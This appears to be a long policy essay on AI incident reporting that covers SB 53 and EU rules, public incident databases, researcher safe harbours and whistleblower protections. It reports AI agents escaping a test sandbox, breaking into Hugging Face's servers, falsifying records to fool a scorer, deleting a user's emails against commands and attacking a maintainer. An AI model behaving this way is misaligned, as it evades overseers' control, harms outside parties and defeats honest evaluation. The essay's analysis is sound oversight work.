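**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents' behaviour fits both of these descriptions fairly well, but the damage was far too small to qualify. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own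 AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but this counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer.** This category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only category that requires neither injury nor large-scale damage.

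OpenAI could not rely on the exception for evaluations, because ExploitGym tests hacking ability, not whether a model will deceive OpenAI. The agents also subverted OpenAI's controls when they left an environment meant to isolate them. An attack by about 700 agents on a real company is reasonable evidence of increased risk.

It is less clear whether the agents used deception. They got out mainly by exploiting weaknesses, which is closer to breaking in than to lying. Some falsified parts of their records, but apparently to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. California's attorney general could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that using someone else's password is a kind of deception. Both readings are arguable, and a company could adopt the narrower one in good faith.

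SB 53 therefore probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. If it did, the deadline was 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had told the public.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers an event that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- Death or serious harm to a person's health. Nobody has reported any.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI developers, but it probably isn't critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and the disruption was not irreversible.
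- Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This could apply if the agents obtained personal data unlawfully.
- Serious harm to property or the environment. This could apply if stolen code and credentials count as property and the harm was serious enough.

The case for reporting is stronger under the Code of Practice, whose five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code and would struggle to argue that running code on 41 of another company's servers was not a serious breach. On this reading, its first report was due on 25 July. European rules may not cover the unreleased prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. Article 73 would not have applied even without the postponement, because an agent taking a cybersecurity test is not a high-risk system under the Act's definition.

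Narrow definitions can keep officials from getting too many reports. If the law had required a report for each moderate-severity alert from OpenAI's monitor of its employees' coding agents, the company would have filed about 200 a month, and the officials reading them might have stopped paying attention, as the nurses did with the sepsis alerts. A better threshold would be any case where a model enters an outside party's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is injured. That would include the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three breaches but exclude almost all of the moderate-severity alerts.

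### What others could learn from a report

Under SB 53, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. For the Hugging Face breach, the description could have been one sentence saying that agents in a cybersecurity test had gained access to another company's servers. Another developer that read this would know that something had gone wrong, but not what to change in its own tests. It would also need to know:

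- Which versions of which models took part, and what instructions they had. Customers who use GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know whether the version they have behaves the same way.
- Which tools, credentials and network connections the agents had, including the shared system that they used as a message board.
- Which safeguards were on and which were off.
- What the agents did and when, from logs with exact times and, where possible, the chain of thought.
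- What warnings staff received and what they decided. Without this, a reader might conclude that OpenAI only needed a better detector, and not better decisions about its alerts.

The Code of Practice requires more than California does. Signatories must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Under Article 73, before informing the authorities, a provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule preserves evidence, since developers update their models often and an investigator can't reproduce a failure in a version that no longer exists.

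Full logs can't go to everyone, because they may contain personal data or working instructions for an attack. A regulator could receive the full logs and pass an edited version to other developers. California has instead exempted incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised, combined information. The state can send the reports to other government bodies, but SB 53 contains no procedure for sharing them with other developers.

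### Two examples from transport

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about the near miss.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, doesn't use these reports as evidence against the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

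People who report also get limited immunity. If the agency learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

A similar system for AI could have collected the warning signs of May and June 2026, none of which SB 53 clearly required anyone to report. But reports would be much harder to keep anonymous, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A detailed report about agents that turned a shared system into a message board might immediately identify the company. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a failure is, because nobody knows what share of failures people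 report.

Mandatory reports can be incomplete, as they were at Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its first reports left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it.

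California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, which took its driverless cars off the state's roads at once. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal safety agency, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and $112,500 to a second California regulator. The total, about $2.1 million, was very little for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. Under SB 53, the only penalty for failing to report an incident is a fine, so California has no equivalent to the permit suspension for putting pressure on an AI developer.

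Regulators could also discover the omission because the robotaxi had recorded a video. Hugging Face's logs could serve the same purpose for the July breach, but if an incident stays inside a developer's own network, outsiders may have no records of it.

In aviation, airlines must report accidents and staff can report near misses confidentially. AI developers need both kinds of reporting, because a company that expects a penalty for everything it reports will tend to report only what others could discover anyway.

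### What regulators have published

Regulators have published very little so far. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start producing summaries of incidents until 1 January 2027, and people can't use the public records law to obtain the reports in the meantime. Outsiders have no reliable way to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the state unless the company or an official discloses this. The reporting duties in New York's law and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act have not started yet. The EU's AI Office may have received reports about general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them.

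California's first summary will be hard to interpret if developers report few incidents. A total of zero for 2026 could mean that no incidents met the definition, that developers missed some that did, or that they noticed some and decided not to report them. The summary will be more informative if the office explains how it checked for unreported incidents.

### A single federal rule

Two proposals in Congress would send incident reports to the US Department of Commerce and limit what states can require. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026). The summary cites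 SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of such statutes. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, so a state could probably require hospitals to report a failing sepsis model.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident looks broader than California's. In the bill's summary, loss of control counts as an incident, with no mention of death or injury. If the full text doesn't require death or injury either, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.

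The bill has not advanced far. It was sent to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had moved no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would let stricter state laws stand, an approach known as floor pre-emption. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have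 to introduce it again.

The other proposal is a draft bill from Anthropic, which would itself have to follow the law. The bill would override state and local rules on reporting critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed to Reuters that it reflects a policy framework the company published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In early November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft.

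#### For and against

Supporters of a single national rule want to spare companies from following many different state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

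These laws apply only to companies that train enormous models, so the argument about small businesses is weak for incident reporting. Duplicate reporting is a more convincing concern, because staff who are still trying to contain an incident might have to compare several definitions and meet deadlines of 3, 5 and 15 days, each with a different form.

Opponents worry that Congress would replace the state laws with something weaker and then leave it unchanged. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a related federal proposal to freeze some state AI laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against the freeze in June. His own bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, but it failed in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable",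 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Anthropic's draft has drawn similar criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that it could prevent stronger regulation later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thinks it is weaker in some important ways, but calls it "pretty reasonable" and credits Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers have. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law.

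Floor pre-emption would answer part of the opponents' objection, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. For example, New York's law could have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident, so it would bring in some reports sooner but fewer overall.

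SB 53 already provides a way to avoid duplicate state and federal reports without overriding state law. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule, and does so, counts as complying with California's. If the federal rule is no longer as strict, the office must withdraw the designation, and California's reporting duty applies again.

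## Reports from users, outside researchers and the press

Mandatory reports start with the developer, but anyone can report an AI system's failure to a journalist or a public database, or post about it on social media. These reports don't need the developer's permission, and they can concern any system, including the many that laws on frontier models don't cover. Their main weakness is that outsiders rarely know how many people use a system, so if reports double, outsiders can't easily tell whether the system has become more dangerous or just has more users.

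### How the public databases collect cases

Journalists, researchers and users submit cases to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each one and group reports about the same event. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically scans news from around the world, so it collects more duplicates.

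Both rely mainly on news coverage. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such collections overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widely spread harms. These collections will probably include a death linked to a chatbot but miss an assistant that gives slightly more people the wrong answer about their benefits.

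The number of database entries can overstate or understate the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, however, two of the 12 matching entries for 2025 described thousands of cases each, so the total number of harms in the 12 entries could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 110,000.

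A perfect count would still combine three things:

recorded cases = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that somebody records.

The recorded share can change for reasons unrelated to the technology. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Readers of that article might recognise and report frauds they would previously have missed, so the database would record an increase even if fraud had not become more common.

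### Correcting the counts

Health agencies have long had to track diseases from late and incomplete reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt their methods to AI incidents in four steps:

1. **Correct for reporting delay.** Recent months look quieter than they were, because some of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. The researchers measure how long earlier reports took to arrive, estimate how many recent ones are missing and raise the recent counts accordingly. The average delay was 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars. For deepfakes, the median since 2021 was one day.
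2. **Divide by exposure, meaning the amount of use.** For self-driving cars, the researchers used the miles that companies reported driving in California. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so they used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
3. **Adjust for media attention.** They compare the counts with Google searches for the topic and remove the part of any rise that search interest predicts. They did this only for deepfakes, because they judged that bursts of news about self-driving cars were too short to distort the trend.
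4. **Look for a change of phase.** Statistical programs search the corrected series for dates when its level or trend shifted. The researchers then assign each period to one of six phases: no recorded cases, rare, expanding rapidly, persistent without effective controls, persistent but controlled, and rare because of controls.

Suppose a database lists 40 cases of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice in one year and 90 in the next. People had 10 million medical conversations with chatbots in the first year and 50 million in the second. By the time of the count, all of the first year's reports have arrived, but only three-quarters of the second year's have. Greater newspaper interest also makes each case in the second year 1.5 times as likely to enter the database.

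| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the database | 40 | 90 | Up 125% |
| After correcting for delay | 40 | 120 | Up 200% |
| Per million conversations | 4 | 2.4 | Down 40% |
| After adjusting for media attention | 4 | 1.6 | Down 60% |

The raw count more than doubled while the rate per conversation fell by more than half. The last row fits a problem that persists but is coming under control, though someone who saw only the first row would probably think the problem was growing rapidly.

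The adjustment for media attention is the least certain, because nobody knows what share of cases goes unrecorded. If journalists had lost interest and the recorded share had fallen below 60% of its first-year level, the same 90 cases would mean that chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation. In the deepfake study, the relationship between search interest and recorded incidents was not statistically significant.

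Mengesha and colleagues studied chatbots and self-harm using estimates instead of database entries, and found that the rate of bad responses fell. They estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for errors in the estimates, they put the probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell at 59%.

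I trust the direction of this result more than the totals. The researchers took failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations and applied them to ordinary ones, which could make the totals much too high. They also had little choice but to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, because OpenAI had published relevant figures and Google, for example, had not. Outsiders can collect reports of harm without a developer's help, but they often need its data to work out how often harm occurs.

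#### A test against official records

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the AI Incident Database with a nearly complete record. The database listed at most four incidents a month, while the state's record listed up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts hardly moved together. When the researchers assigned phases to each count separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance.

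The database was also misleading about Cruise's robotaxis. After Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in state records dropped to almost zero, but the database showed a slight rise because of news coverage.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model can't determine the phase from news reports alone, and that experts should interpret the data using their knowledge of the industry. They read the incident reports and identified Waymo's first incident and Cruise's arrival and departure as the main changes in California. This is a reasonable use of the database but a weak test of expert judgement, because the researchers had also analysed the official records. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the state's data.

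### Searching public posts for scheming

Journalists are unlikely to report a coding agent that deletes a file and lies about it, but the user may post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched for such posts on X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their search had four stages:

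1. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant and left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions told it to assume an ordinary error if in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
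4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. In another incident, an agent kept deleting or archiving a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop.

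Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more discussion of scheming can't easily explain the whole increase. But the researchers had no measure of how much people were using AI agents, and companies released several popular ones during those months. If use also grew by a factor of 4.9, the rate of incidents per use did not change.

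To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint ratings was 0.77. Claude therefore seems about as good as a person at rating a given post, but this doesn't establish how many of the 698 incidents are real. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 400 of the irrelevant posts it read, about 450 of the 895 posts it accepted would be false, and a check of 52 posts would probably miss the problem. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents received the minimum score of 5. Some screenshots may also be fake, and scheming is often hard to distinguish from a misunderstood instruction.

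Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that searching posts could reveal an incident within minutes, while databases built on news can take days, weeks or months. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the methods work and did not measure the difference. Their evidence for better coverage is stronger, because the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. Posts also miss some incidents, since employees may have to keep their work confidential.

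### Adding up weak complaints

A single complaint may be too vague or unreliable to act on, even when a hundred similar ones would be convincing. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme in which people report bad experiences with one particular AI system, an organisation analyses the reports together over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The incident databases, by contrast, collect separate events involving any AI system.

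Suppose the assistant that answers questions about benefits normally gets 100 complaints a week from people it has told they don't qualify. It is right about 65 of these people and wrong about 35. An update then doubles its errors, and complaints rise to 135 a week. Nearly half the complaints are still mistaken, and nobody has checked which. But if complaints arrived independently at the usual rate, there would be 135 or more in less than one week in a thousand, so the developer has good reason to investigate.

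Counting complaints separately for each group can reveal failures that the total hides. If the update affects only self-employed people, their complaints might rise from 4 a week to 12 while the total rises from 100 to 108. A total of 108 is unremarkable, but 12 or more complaints from that group would happen by chance only about once in a thousand weeks. Checking more groups produces more false alarms, however. With 50 groups of that size, the organisation should expect one about every five months.

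During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of reports in the US government's system for vaccine side effects helped to show that the increased risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by group earlier could have confirmed this sooner.

A scheme for AI would need several things to work:

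- Each report has to identify the system, and preferably its version, or the organisation can't link a rise in complaints to an update.
- The organisation needs a normal rate for comparison, and some idea of who tends to complain. If use rises by 35%, complaints will probably rise by about 35% too.
- People have to know that the scheme exists and recognise that something went wrong.
- Somebody has to act on the pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying patterns in them.

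It also matters who runs the scheme. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but it can also ignore the results. An outside organisation can publish the results but may know only what people report. A customer such as a hospital is in between, as it can collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up appointments, warn its staff and press the supplier for a correction.

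Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Social media sometimes serves the purpose by accident, as when complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread on X and OpenAI withdrew it. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing severe delusions that seemed connected to long conversations with ChatGPT, but these accounts led to no comparable public response. The delusions were harder to fix than a bad update and harder to convey in a funny screenshot.

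### How outsiders get shut out

People can complain about a failure without using the system again, but a researcher usually has to reproduce it many times, often through an account that the developer can close.

Usage policies prohibit many of the outputs that safety researchers need to test for. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone sabotage a water supply, a researcher has to ask it, and an automatic classifier may mistake her for a saboteur. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Even if a company never carries out the threat, a researcher who needs the same account for her other work might decide not to run the test.

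Researchers also face legal risks. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account. It also may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice, because that isn't clearly security research.

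Some companies pay for reports through "bug bounties". The payment can keep finders quiet if the rules let them publish only with the company's consent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure, including the bounty programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI. Allowing disclosure is better than a general ban on publishing, but researchers also need to know who decides when they can publish. Only three of the 12 channels accepted anonymous reports.

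*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those policies usually accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, but only 17% accepted reports of made-up answers. So if an AI product gave a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, the company's bounty team would usually have no obligation to consider the tenant's report.

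Companies that have a channel for reports may still not respond. Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several companies their language models were vulnerable to invisible characters in text. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

The same flaw can affect models from several companies, and a researcher currently has to warn each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors. Reporting forms range from 7 fields to 53, and most ask only for the model's name to identify the system. The name alone may not be enough to reproduce a problem, because the same model can behave differently on the developer's website and inside another company's product.

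Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool with six required questions. It produces a standard report that a researcher can send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once, so if one developer ignores it, the others still know about the flaw. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool also doesn't protect the person who sends the report.

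### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against such researchers and not to close their accounts. A researcher protected only from legal action could still lose access halfway through a study.

A researcher's protection then depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A researcher about to embarrass one of these companies would have had to trust it to judge her motives fairly. The proposal would take the decision away from the company.

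*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds the conditions that researchers disclose flaws responsibly, obey other laws, and not take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without waiting for legislation.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models behind many AI products, offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It protects researchers only when a company adopts it, and it isn't clear that any frontier developer has since adopted this or another comprehensive safe harbour. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still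 described such protections as essential.

Even a generous safe harbour would leave gaps. One company's promise doesn't bind other companies whose systems a test might reach. A company also can't make it legal to possess images of child sexual abuse, so a researcher who finds that a model produces them may commit a crime by saving the evidence. And a safe harbour doesn't give outsiders access to internal models, such as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

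### The developers' case, and disclosure with a deadline

Developers have good reasons to set some limits. A criminal who wants help with hacking can claim to be a researcher, and a company that has promised not to ban researchers might hesitate to stop him. Publishing a working attack before a fix exists helps anyone who wants to use it, and retraining a model can take much longer than correcting a line of code. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a shared collection of unfixed flaws would be useful to attackers. Companies also receive vague or duplicate reports, which take staff time away from fixing real problems.

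The conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing* address much of the concern about criminals, because protection depends on what people did, whatever they call themselves. A company could still suspend an account that seemed to be causing immediate harm, as long as the researcher could quickly appeal to someone independent. Standard forms should lead to fewer unusable reports.

Software security already has a procedure for handling unfixed flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days. After that, the researcher can publish the flaw even if the company hasn't repaired it. This gives the company time to protect its users without letting it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

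Disclosing a flaw is harder when several companies' AI systems share it. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes five companies' chatbots reveal private data, and after 90 days only two have fixed it. If she publishes the phrase, she exposes the users of the other three. She could instead name the affected products and describe the danger but withhold the phrase, which would let users protect themselves and put pressure on the companies to fix the flaw. An independent coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, could decide whether a company that asks for more time has a good reason.

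Secrecy makes sense only for flaws that an attacker could exploit. If a researcher discovers that the benefits assistant wrongly turns people away, publishing the error doesn't help attackers, and more people miss their deadlines every week it stays secret. She should tell the company and the public on the same day.

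## How insiders are kept from speaking

Any user of the benefits assistant might discover that it wrongly turns people away. But when OpenAI's agents improvised a message board in the spring of 2026, only people inside the company could have reported it. Staff can also learn of a danger while it is still a plan, before outsiders have a product to test. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, describes how employees of AI companies spent part of that summer discussing plans for models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

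A company can keep a failure secret by making each employee who knows about it less likely to report it. Suppose ten people know, and each has a 20% chance of telling somebody outside. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. If fear lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 18%. If only two people know, the same change lowers it from 36% to 4%. Real employees don't decide independently, since one colleague's dismissal can frighten all of them at once.

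### How a company can keep staff quiet

Most employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. A non-disparagement clause differs in that it forbids criticism even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. A former employee who repeats a complaint from a newspaper discloses no secret, but she may still break the clause.

Money can make people sign agreements to stay silent. Staff at the leading AI companies receive much of their pay in shares. While a company is private, they usually can't sell those shares on a stock market and often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this gives a company great power over its staff. An employee with $2 million in shares and a 5% chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $100,000,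 while most of the benefit of her warning goes to other people.

An employee who is fired for reporting a failure loses her income and her access to the evidence, so she can no longer check whether the failure has continued. Colleagues who see this may be less willing to report failures themselves.

A company that suspects a leak may also ask to search employees' personal phones. This can identify the leaker, but it also shows the company who has been talking to journalists, officials or safety organisations about things they are allowed to discuss. Employees who expect such a search may avoid these conversations or set their messages to delete automatically, which then looks suspicious.

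A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent even though no enforceable rule forbids them to speak. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

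### Secrets worth keeping

A company has the right to stop an employee from publishing a model's weights, a customer's medical records or a working cyberattack, and it can reasonably keep its designs secret from competitors and foreign spies.

A restriction on what employees can say is easier to defend if it covers specific information rather than opinions, ends when the need for secrecy ends, and leaves employees a way to warn someone who can act, such as a board member or regulator. A lifelong ban on criticism doesn't meet the first two conditions. A rule against sending source code to a friend at another laboratory meets all three if the employee can still show the code to a regulator who will keep it confidential.

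A model's design can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. If a new design makes a model's chain of thought less informative, people outside the company need to know that monitoring will get harder, but an employee who explains why may give away valuable research. She can often avoid this by saying that the next model will be harder to monitor without describing how it works. This won't satisfy a sceptic who wants proof, so someone both sides trust has to see the confidential details.

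### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years working on governance and forecasting. At the time, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, traces such terms back to 2017.

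Kokotajlo refused to sign. The shares he put at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He explained this in an online comment on 11 May. Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

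OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled a former employee's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the exit agreements allowed it, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the terms. The threat apparently worked even if OpenAI never carried it out. By one outside estimate, more than 500 people may have signed, and the public learned of the agreements only after somebody refused to sign.

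OpenAI then removed the clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from their promises, except where the promises were mutual. According to AIWI, only five people have publicly confirmed their release, although others may have had no reason to announce it.

#### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

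- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

Companies will find the last request the hardest to accept, because it covers some information they have good reason to protect.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group called the company reckless but offered few details. This is a fair complaint, since readers had little to check. But the signatories had confidentiality agreements that may have prevented them from giving details. Kokotajlo was still bound by the obligations he accepted when he joined, even though he had refused to take on new ones. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed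 that debate was crucial, and pointed out that staff had had access to an anonymous hotline since April.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. The SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked OpenAI to confirm by 13 August that it had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns.

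OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the promise is legally binding and criticises the policy for not clearly separating investigations from the company's lawyers and executives.

Kokotajlo also described pressure beyond contracts. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI, and that this had a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish such work. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

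### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

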